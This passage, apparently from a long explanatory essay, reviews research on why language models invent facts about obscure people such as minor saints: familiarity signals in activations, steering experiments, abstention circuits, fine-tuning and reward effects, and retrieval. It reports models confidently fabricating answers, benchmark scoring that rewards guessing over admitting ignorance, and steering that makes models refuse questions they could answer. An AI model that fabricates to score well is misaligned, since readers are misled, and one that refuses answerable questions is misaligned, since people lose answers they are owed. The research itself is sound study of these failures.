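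They tested this with 12,293 factual prompts on Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They classed a wrong answer as "associated" if it depended on the subject's name more than the average correct answer did, which they measured by blocking information from the name. Other wrong answers were "unassociated", such as guessing "Portland" as the birthplace of someone the model had no information about. Their best probe separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral, but separated correct answers from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69 and 0.63.

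Some of that gap exists because Cheang and colleagues classed errors as associated when a model had processed them in a similar way to correct answers. The objection still seems right, and it applies mostly to well-known subjects. In the least popular group, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors, 5% were correct and only 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 34% were unassociated errors, 52% were correct and 14% were associated errors. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. A probe should usually be able to detect the kind of error a model makes when it invents a birthplace for an obscure banker.

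Obscure saints may be an exception because many of them share a name with a famous saint. If a question about St Martin, bishop of Corvenne, leads a model to tell the story of Martin of Tours and his cloak, its activations might look like those of a model recalling a fact. Legends are as much a problem here as in comparing answers, because a model that says Procopius was a soldier is recalling something it learned.

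The smaller Polish study shows that a model's activations can mark a name as familiar even when its answers about that person are wrong. The smallest Bielik model's activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but its five answers were not all correct for any of the 42 famous athletes. The three larger models gave five correct answers for 2, 10 and 19 of them. Brzezinka's strict judge and a length limit that cut off some answers may have lowered these counts, but the models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Among the famous athletes, no measure based on activations consistently separated correct answers from wrong ones.

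Activations may contain other information about whether an answer is right. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a latent that was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones. On ordinary web text, it responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, so if one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, it would be more active before the right one about a quarter of the time.

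## Does the model use that signal when it decides whether to answer?

A model can use the signal, but how much it does seems to vary from model to model. Researchers can make a model decline or answer by pushing a familiarity signal far beyond its usual strength. Ordinary differences in the signal had a large effect in some tests and almost none in others. None of these experiments involved saints.

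### Declining by default

The most detailed proposal for how a model might use the signal comes from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small commercial model. The researchers traced which internal features (much like the latents of the last section) contributed to particular answers. One group of features, labelled "can't answer", leads the model to decline. This group receives input from features that are active whenever a user talks to the assistant, so the model declines by default. Any personal name also tends to activate features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.

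Features for familiar people and topics inhibit both groups. If someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, these features become active and suppress the default, so the model answers "Basketball". The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model responds to the same question about him by apologising and explaining that it has no record of such an athlete. It still produced a guess when the researchers gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, continuing with "Pickleball".

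The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features by much more than they vary in ordinary use and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

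### When a familiar name releases an answer

This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is not. The researchers asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous AI paper that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Claude answered that it could not confidently name one.

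Several features that were active for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. It seems that recognising Karpathy's name was enough to make the model answer, even though it had recalled none of his papers. This example covers one question, and the researchers chose to present cases where their method gave a clear result, so it doesn't show how many fabrications arise this way.

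The same thing might happen with saints who share a name, although this is an inference. A question about St Martin, bishop of Corvenne, contains "St Martin", the usual name for Martin of Tours. If those words activate the features for a known saint, they could suppress the model's default of declining to answer. The model would then have to write about a bishop who isn't in its training data, and could draw on the stock plot or on the life of his namesake.

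Claude declined to answer about Michael Batkin, who shares a first name with Michael Jordan, so a shared first name alone is evidently not enough to make it answer. But few people call Jordan just "Michael", whereas people often identify a saint mainly by his first name. The risk of fabrication should be greatest when a question gives only "St Martin" and a detail about an obscure saint of that name, and smallest when the saint has an unusual name.

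### Steering a model towards or away from an answer

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs. In its simplest form, researchers choose a direction *d*, which is a list of numbers as long as the activations, and add a multiple of it:

*x*_new = *x* + α*d*

A larger α pushes the model further along *d*. If *d* is the "unknown" latent's direction, a positive α makes any name look less familiar.

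Ferrando and colleagues used the latents they had found in the smaller Gemma 2 model to steer its chat version. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and steered its activations at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message. When they steered with the "unknown" latent, the model declined almost every question. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player.

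Strengthening the "known" latent reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model fabricate. For example, the model normally declined to say when "the player Wilson Brown", who does not exist, was born, but it invented an answer when the latent was strengthened. The model declined far less often after the researchers altered its parameters so that no part of it could write along the "unknown" direction. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

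Part of the effect may come from how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma, some attention heads (units within the attention layers) copy a subject's attributes from its name to the place where the answer begins. They attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" latent, these heads attended less to the name, even when the name was a known one. Strengthening the latent may therefore hinder recall as well as encourage the model to decline.

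Brzezinka asked a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, questions in Polish about the famous, obscure and invented athletes from the smaller Polish study. While it answered, he steered its activations along the difference between its average activations for famous names and for all the others. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for famous names from 0.24 to 1.00. Steering towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented names from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people it had previously declined to describe.

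Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal in Polish. They are a rather weak control, though, because at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, they garbled every answer, which would have prevented a readable refusal too.

Brzezinka also found a separate direction for refusal in a later layer. Pushing away from it cut the refusal rate for unfamiliar athletes from 0.73 to 0.36, but pushing towards it barely raised that rate and had no effect on famous names. The familiarity direction had a stronger effect.

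These are large effects, but Brzezinka points out that they don't prove that the model normally decides this way. A strong push along a direction could change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to decide. The push also applied at every token while the model was writing its answer, not only when it read the name, and the direction came from the same athletes used in the test.

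### Keeping the signal within its usual range

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this objection on the two Gemma latents. They first repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. They used a language model to judge whether each reply contained a substantive answer, and checked its judgements against those of two people. The original scoring method, which looks for stock phrases, would have given 92% instead of 79%.

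They then set the "unknown" latent to fixed values at the last token of the name. When left unchanged, the latent had a median value of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7 on 400 new questions. The published steering pushes it to about 118, nearly four times that maximum. The table shows the results for a high but natural value and for the value that steering reaches.

| | Value of the latent | Questions on which the model abstained |
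|---|---|---|
| **No change** | varies, median 4.8 | 37.0% |
| **High natural value** | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| **Value reached by steering** | 117.8 | 49.0% |

A value near the top of the natural range added only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). The extreme value added 12 points, still much less than the 46 points from the published steering, probably because the published method also changes every later token of the prompt.

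In a different test, Che and Li built a direction for refusing instructions and set it to its average value for prompts that told the model to refuse. Refusals rose by 29 points. Setting a direction to a natural value can therefore affect refusals, so an inability to detect any effect doesn't explain the small result for the "unknown" latent.

### One thing, two names

Che and Li tested the "known" latent by asking about the same thing under a common name and a rare one. For example, they asked for the genre of the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, then asked again using the abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and made the "known" latent more active.

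Copying the latent's value from the common-name question into the rare-name question changed accuracy by −0.2 points, though it should have raised accuracy if the latent caused the better answers. Copying all of the model's activations at the same token and layer raised accuracy by 10.6 points, almost the whole difference between the two kinds of question. So the information the model needed to answer was in its activations at the end of the name, but not in this latent.

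Saints often have several names. Procopius, for example, is first called Neanias in his legend. A model might well recall more about him under one name than the other, and its activations at the two names could differ accordingly. But a "known" latent that responds to the name with better recall would only be a sign of that difference. This test measured correct answers, not whether the model declined, so it doesn't show whether the latent helps cause the model to give a wrong answer instead of declining.

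### Installation, removal and rescue

Three further tests measure how much of the difference in abstention between known and unknown names depends on the signal. Che and Li paired each question about a known entity with one of the same type about an unknown entity, then swapped the signal's values between the two questions.

In installation, researchers copy the signal's value from the unknown name into the question about the known one. If the signal is enough to make the model abstain, the model should abstain about as often as it does for unknown names. In removal, they copy the known name's value into the question about the unknown one. If the model relies on the signal, it should abstain less often.

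In the rescue test, the researchers first edit an earlier layer to make the unknown name look known, so the model abstains less often. They then leave that edit in place but restore the signal's original value in a later layer. If the earlier edit worked through the signal, the model should abstain more often again.

Each result is a share of the effect that the signal could account for:

installation = (*K*′ − *K*) ÷ (*U* − *K*)

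removal = (*U* − *U*′) ÷ (*U* − *K*)

rescue = (*R* − *E*) ÷ (*U* − *E*)

*K* and *U* are the numbers of abstentions for known and unknown names in the unedited model, and *K*′ and *U*′ are the numbers after the exchange. *E* is the number for unknown names after the earlier edit alone, and *R* is the number after the signal is restored.

Che and Li applied the tests to each latent and to a broader familiarity direction, the difference between a model's average activations for known and unknown names. For Gemma, they used 148 pairs of questions. The unedited model abstained on 45 of the questions about known names and 86 of those about unknown names, a gap of 41. Installing the direction's values raised abstentions on known names from 45 to 56, or 0.27 of the gap (11/41). Removing the direction lowered abstentions on unknown names from 86 to 61, or 0.61 of the gap (25/41). The earlier edit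 had lowered them from 86 to 64, and restoring the direction brought them back only to 66, or 0.09 of that drop (2/22).

| | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Unknown" latent, Gemma** | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| **"Known" latent, Gemma** | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |
| **Familiarity direction, Gemma** | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| **Familiarity direction, Llama** | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

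All four intervals for the latents include zero, but they are wide enough that installing the "unknown" latent could account for as much as a third of the gap. These results show that neither latent is the main control on whether the model answers, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. The "unknown" latent is naturally only 4.6 units higher on average for the unknown name in a pair, whereas the published steering raises it by about 113.

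Llama's direction gave the strongest sign that ordinary familiarity can affect whether a model answers. Without intervention, Llama abstained on 30% of 400 questions about known names and 75% of questions about unknown names. When Che and Li gave the known names the values that unknown names have along this direction, the model abstained on 70%. But removing the direction lowered abstention on unknown names only from 75% to 72%, possibly because other parts of the model also carry the information that a name is unknown.

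The pattern was the opposite in Gemma. Making an unknown name look known led the model to answer many questions it had otherwise declined, but it still answered most questions about known names when they were made to look unknown.

Of these tests, removal is the closest to the problem of the two Martins, because it gives an unfamiliar name the signal of a familiar one. Gemma's result suggests that a model might often invent an answer about a saint who resembles a famous namesake when it would otherwise decline to answer, while Llama's suggests that the resemblance would hardly matter. This comparison is again an inference, since a shared name changes much more than one direction in the activations.

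The tests can produce high scores when a signal does control an outcome. Che and Li also ran them on 147 features that help a very small model choose between singular and plural verbs. Installation and removal both scored 0.95, and rescue scored 0.88. Those scores depended partly on how the researchers wrote the values into the model. A second method matched the requested values more exactly, but the installation score fell to 0.80 and the rescue score to 0.56. The low scores for familiarity likewise apply to particular edits at one token and one layer, and a signal spread over several places could have a larger effect.

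### Detection without control

An earlier study of the same Gemma model found that detecting an unfamiliar name did not reliably stop the model from making up an answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked it about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards (AUROC 1.000), but the model still made up answers to roughly 70% of the questions about invented things.

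Researchers tried several ways to make the model decline when it detected an invented name. The difference between the average activations for invented and real names perfectly distinguished the two, but adding this difference to the model's activations made it decline less often. Amplifying a latent that responded to unrecognised names, by up to 50 times, had no effect on refusals.

A third direction partly worked, cutting made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. The researchers built it from the model's output vocabulary by contrasting cautious first words such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The". They call it a detection direction because it also separates invented names from real ones, but it is not a pure measure of familiarity, since the way it was built also makes the model more likely to begin its answer cautiously.

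Galeone and colleagues attribute the gap to the angle between two directions in the model's activations, their vocabulary-based detection direction and a direction for refusal. The cosine between the two was 0.12, an angle of about 83°, so moving the activations ten units along the detection direction moves them only 1.2 units along the refusal direction. Across four models, the cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

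That explanation is less convincing than the failed steering itself. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a cosine of 0.20 but declined all the questions about invented things, so a wide angle doesn't prevent a model from declining. Galeone and colleagues also found that the cosine couldn't predict which behaviours are easy to steer. In Brzezinka's experiment, too, the familiarity and refusal directions were almost perpendicular (a cosine of −0.14), but familiarity still controlled refusal completely. Steering a middle layer changes what the later layers compute, which can affect the answer in ways that the angle between two directions doesn't measure.

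They then turned the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction and used it to steer the model on harder questions. Some of these questions had no obviously invented name, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" Steering raised the share of these that the model declined from 13% to 60%. For more obviously invented names, refusals rose from 40% to 73%. The model wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real things.

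Turning the direction may have contributed little. This test compared the turned direction with no steering, not with the original direction. In a smaller trial on 20 invented things, the model refused 85% of the time with the original direction and 90% with the turned one, a difference of one question.

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for a usable signal in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. One latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it did not make the model better at declining when it should. Switching off 200 features at once had a far larger effect than switching off 200 random ones. A check of the answers showed that the model was fabricating more, though the effect could at first have looked like a way to control when it declines. On known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right ones fell from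 8% to none.

The model initially answered only 8% of these questions correctly, so the test offers little evidence about entities it knew well. It still suggests that changing how often a model declines does not necessarily make it better at choosing when to decline.

### Signals that never reach the answer

A model can have a familiarity signal and still not decline to answer. Brzezinka collected 1,600 answers from each of four models, 1,200 about real Polish people and places and 400 about invented ones. Probes could distinguish real names from invented ones in Bielik 11B, PLLuM 12B and Qwen3 14B, but none of these three models declined a single question.

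Gemma 4 12B declined 44% of the questions about real entities and 62% of those about invented ones. It declined 52% to 64% of the questions about real people, depending on their occupation, but only 3% of those about real cities. The model appears to decline biographical questions more readily in general, in addition to any response to unfamiliar names. This might reduce fabrication about a medieval bishop, but nobody has tested whether it extends to saints.

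A signal can also reach the decision but be outweighed. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model began its reply, they compared the scores of its most likely opening for an answer and its most likely opening for an abstention. The difference shows whether the model leans toward answering or abstaining, and that leaning matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

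They traced this difference to a small set of attention heads and feed-forward layers, typically about 5% of the total. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the existing lean towards answering. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the questions that had no available answer, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for a small Gemma model.

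This differs from the account of Claude, in which declining is the default and familiarity has to overcome it. The two accounts cover different models and different questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and passages that lacked the necessary information, not questions about obscure people. Either mechanism could still lead a model to invent a date for a saint. A familiar name might switch off Claude's default too easily, or, under the other mechanism, doubts about the name might arise too late.

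### What survives of each reading

The evidence is consistent with familiarity being one of several influences on whether a model answers. Natural values of the broader direction substantially changed abstention in both models, though in opposite tests, and the work on Claude also fits this view. At least for the published Gemma latents, Che and Li's tests contradict the stronger claim that familiarity acts as a single switch, with the model declining whenever it doesn't know a name.

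Llama's abstention rate rose from 30% to 70% when known names were given ordinary values taken from unknown ones. This increase can't be explained by the opposite reading, that the signal merely accompanies the decision and steering works only because it forces the model into an unusual state. That reading does fit the single latents and the models that never decline fairly well.

A model may answer a question about an obscure saint because the name is familiar from a more famous one. To test this, researchers could ask a model about invented bishops, half with familiar names such as Martin or Nicholas and half with rare names such as Aldemar. If the model declined less often for the familiar names, they could replace the familiarity signal in those questions with the signal from the rare names. If the model then declined as often as it did for the rare names, that would suggest the signal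 was enough to account for the difference. If the rate did not change, the model would probably be using some other clue, such as the form of the question or the stories attached to the name.

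## How do later training and access to sources change the guessing?

Post-training can make a model guess more or less often without changing what it knows, because it teaches the model what to do when it has no answer. Access to documents helps by supplying facts the model lacks. Neither has eliminated fabrication in tests so far, and documents help least with saints whose only source is a late legend.

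Suppose a model can recall the answers to 40 of 100 questions about minor saints. Post-training can change which questions the model answers without changing the facts it has stored. If the model learns to answer every question, it will get up to 60 wrong. If it learns to abstain exactly when recall fails, it will get none wrong. If it becomes too cautious, it might abstain on 80 questions and withhold 20 correct answers.

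### Learning how to respond to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how a model learns one of these habits during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. When an example covers a familiar fact, the model can learn to answer correctly from what it has already stored. When the fact is unfamiliar, the model can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of response usually goes with such questions. Kang and colleagues proposed that the model then gives the same kind of response to any other unfamiliar question.

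Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version, the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters, and in another, half were B and half were C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer each model's answers came to the mix of letters it had seen for the unfamiliar questions in training.

One experiment with trivia questions compared models trained on three sets of examples. The first set gave the correct answer to every question, and the resulting model made more errors as questions became less familiar. The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often on unfamiliar questions. The third contained as many "I don't know" replies but did not limit them to unfamiliar questions, and the model abstained about as often on familiar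 questions as on unfamiliar ones.

Accurate training examples can therefore encourage fabrication. If a trainer writes an answer that correctly gives the feast day of Martin of Corvenne, a model that never learned the date is trained to state one anyway. Extending the trivia test's result to saints is an inference, though a close one.

Kang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They tested two reward schemes, both of which gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining scored 0, it increasingly said "I don't know".

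For longer texts, a separate reward model often has to estimate an answer's accuracy, and it can be wrong about unfamiliar subjects too. Kang and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model scored unfamiliar material far too high. They trained a more cautious one on graded answers from the same base model, so that most of its unfamiliar examples had low scores.

In biographies, the average share of true claims was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model, and 64% with the cautious one. Despite its greater caution, the last model made at least as many true claims as the first. But over a third of its claims were still false, and this was a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

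### Teaching a model new facts

Training on unfamiliar facts can also damage what a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each of their questions many times. They labelled a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. Its accuracy on new questions closely followed the formula

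accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

where *K* and *U* are the shares of all the training examples that are known and unknown facts the model has learned to answer. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Once it has learned the other half too, its expected score falls to 36.4%.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, so stopping training early avoided most of the harm. Removing the unknown examples also worked. In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts. Accuracy on questions the base model had always answered correctly was 95.6% when they stopped early, but 55.8% when they continued until the model had memorised every example.

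Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in newer models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points as a model learned unknown ones, but stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

To find the cause, researchers taught models which countries various invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After the models were taught a million new facts, their accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. With 10,000 facts, the drop also grew steadily as the invented names became more realistic, from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for complete names.

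Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference. In their simplified model of memory, the effect of a new fact on an old one is

change in the old answer = push towards the new answer × overlap between the two names

where the overlap is how similar the model's internal representations of the names are. "Bergadena" overlaps with real cities, so learning that it is in Greece can lead the model to place Milan there too. By the same reasoning, training a model on a calendar of obscure Martins could damage what it knows about Martin of Tours, though nobody has tested this with saints.

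Training on random codes should teach a model to attempt unfamiliar questions just as much as training on realistic names does, so a general habit of guessing cannot easily explain the difference between the two. This doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, because Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on questions the model could previously answer, not on unfamiliar ones.

Developers can prevent much of the damage. Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss from 15 points to about 2 by penalizing the model for drifting too far from the outputs of an earlier version, and it still learned nearly as many new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to add a few known facts late in training.

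Fine-tuning may still be a poor way to teach a model about minor saints. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model correctly answered up to 80% of questions that resembled its training data, but recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. The models in the interference experiments did learn their new facts, but the test used the same questions as their training.

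### When does guessing pay?

Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication survives post-training partly because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, even if the guess is a saint's feast day picked at random, which earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

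Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank an honest admission below a fair answer containing a fabrication. Developers who choose between versions of a model by these scores will tend to favour the one that guesses. The researchers argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't change this as long as the main tests still reward guessing.

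Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering breaks even when the model's confidence equals the threshold. Suppose the model is 30% confident that the feast of Martin of Corvenne is on 9 June. The table shows its expected score for answering at different thresholds.

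| Threshold (*t*) | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0.30 | Answer |
| **0.2** | 0.25 | 0.125 | Answer |
| **0.3** | 0.43 | 0 | Either |
| **0.5** | 1 | −0.40 | Abstain |
| **0.75** | 3 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| **0.9** | 9 | −6.00 | Abstain |

Kang and colleagues trained a model to abstain using a reward scheme that fits this analysis. The model received 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so guessing breaks even at 60% confidence (2 × 0.6 = 3 × 0.4). Their experiment is direct evidence that rewards can change how readily a model guesses. Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much of the fabrication in commercial assistants comes from developers' pursuit of test scores, so that part of their argument is plausible but unproven.

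The remedy would also help less with questions about saints than with questions about birthdays. In the earlier example, where 60% of martyrs were beheaded, a threshold of 0.5 would favour answering "beheaded" even if no text records how a particular martyr died. An ordinary quiz would not expose this problem because its questions have known answers. The model would need to estimate whether any record exists as well as how likely its guess is to be true.

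### Abstention in recent models

Some developers now report wrong answers and abstentions separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compared Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions without access to documents. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, within the margin of error, but higher than those of all other Claude models.

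The newer model abstained less, which added slightly more wrong answers than right ones and so slightly lowered its net score (right answers minus wrong ones). In an invented example with 100 questions, the older model gets 60 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30, for a net score of 50. The newer one gets 65 right and 16 wrong and abstains on 19, for a net score of 49. By abstaining on 11 more questions, the older model avoids six wrong answers but withholds five right ones.

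*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model correctly answered 70.2% of questions on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 subject areas. The remaining 30% or so on each test includes both wrong answers and abstentions, so these figures alone don't show how often the model fabricated.

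A third test in the summary is closer to the problem of obscure saints. Its questions, in 12 languages, come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when researchers collected them. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of these incorrectly, the lowest rate among the models compared. Many local saints probably have articles in only one language, but a saint known from a single line in a calendar has no article.

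### Answering from documents

Retrieval means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. It can supply a fact the model never learned, but the model may still ignore the document or add details from memory. Kalai and colleagues point out that retrieval also leaves the reward for guessing in place, because a model that finds nothing useful can still gain points by guessing.

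In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried to make models depend more on documents by preventing them from learning facts about named things. A program replaced names in the pretraining text with labels such as "PERSON184", using the same label for a name throughout a document. When someone asks a question, the program also masks the names in the question and documents, then restores them in the answer.

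Without documents, these models recalled almost nothing. One with 1.7 billion parameters answered 2.1% of questions correctly on a standard test of recall, compared with 27.3% for an ordinary model trained on the same text with the names left in. With documents from a Wikipedia search, the masked model did better and abstained more often.

| | Score, ordinary model | Score, masked model | Abstentions, ordinary model | Abstentions, masked model |
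|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions (Google searches)** | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% | 19% |
| **TriviaQA (trivia)** | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% | 17% |
| **FEVER (checking claims)** | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% | 20% |

Both models scored lower when the search results lacked the right passage. The ordinary model fell from 86.1 to 54.3, and the masked one from 89.4 to 62.7. The masked model was more robust, but masking did not make up for a failed search. In a version where the models could choose when to search, the masked one searched more often and gave fewer unsupported answers (13.2% against 21.5% on Natural Questions).

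These models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned them for each test. Masking might help with the two Martins, because a model given only "PERSON1" has no name to link to the story of the cloak. But a model trained on thousands of Lives in which "PERSON1" refuses to sacrifice and dies by the sword could still learn the standard plot without learning about any one martyr.

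The program would also have trouble with saints' names. It missed an estimated 13% of names, and was more likely to miss rare ones. It usually gives different labels to different names for the same person, so it could treat Procopius and Neanias as two men.

### A system for short historical biographies

The closest test of retrieval on minor historical figures comes from China, where Li, Li and colleagues (2025, *AIstorian lets AI be a historian*) built a system to write biographies of *jinshi*, holders of the highest degree in the imperial examinations. They had 173 expert-written biographies and a collection of old Chinese texts of about 220,000 characters.

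The sources are formulaic. Each entry gives a man's name, other names, home town and career in the same order, so a program can extract these details and link them to the original passage. A model fine-tuned on the expert biographies then writes a new one from the relevant passages. After each sentence, a checker compares every claim with those passages. If a claim is missing from them, the system rewrites the sentence. If a claim contradicts them, another part of the system tries to correct it, and if the passages disagree with one another, it refers the conflict to a human expert.

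Experts found at least one hallucination in 39.29% of the system's biographies, compared with 75% for the best rival system. The system averaged 0.43 false claims per biography, against 1.64. All the published rates are multiples of 1/28, so the experts probably graded 28 biographies, of which 11 had a hallucination. Without the checking and correction, 57.14% of the biographies had a hallucination, or 16 out of 28.

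Access to good documents did not by itself prevent fabrication. A general model with 72 billion parameters received passages from the same retrieval system, but 96.43% of its biographies contained a hallucination, with an average of 3.41 false claims each. The fine-tuned model was about a tenth of the size, so training to write these biographies seems to have mattered more than size.

Retrieving more documents does not always help either. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tested models on the history of the same examinations. When the number of retrieved passages rose from 10 to 20, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 18.65 to 16.35, while its reasoning version's score rose slightly, from 19.25 to 19.94.

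The *jinshi* are more like Julian the banker than like St Procopius. Their records are short and formulaic, but the formula organises career facts rather than supplying a plot. A similar system could probably do well with lists of bishops or officials, but legends would be much harder.

### What retrieval cannot mend

The checker in Li and colleagues' system tests whether the documents support a claim, not whether the claim is true. If a search found only the latest legend of Procopius, a model could write that he was duke of Alexandria and pass the check. The reader could then take the legend for history.

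Asking an expert when sources disagree doesn't help if there is only one source. A search for St Ephysius of Cagliari could return a complete and consistent Life that gives no sign of being the Procopius legend with a few places changed. To notice this, the system would have to compare the Life with those of other saints, as Delehaye did. It would also need to know when each text was written and what its author had copied, and to tell the reader.

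Retrieval also cannot find what nobody recorded. If the only document about Martin of Corvenne is his line in the calendar of saints, retrieving it can correct a wrong feast day but cannot supply his mother's name. Retrieval can still show how little is recorded about him, which is useful if the model reports this instead of inventing the rest of his biography.

A web search may seem to confirm a fabricated detail by finding a page that another model wrote. Suppose a website publishes an invented biography in which Martin has a brother who is a physician. A system that retrieves the page will find support for the brother, and if five other sites copy the page, it will find six sources that seem independent. Asking for citations helps only if someone checks that the cited text exists and mentions him.

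A closed collection of old texts, like the one Li and colleagues used, avoids most of this risk. But their system also searches the web when it lacks background knowledge, which could bring such pages back in. Graders who accepted these pages as sources could count one model's invention as evidence for another's answer. If the page and its copies later enter a model's training text, the model might recall the physician brother without searching.
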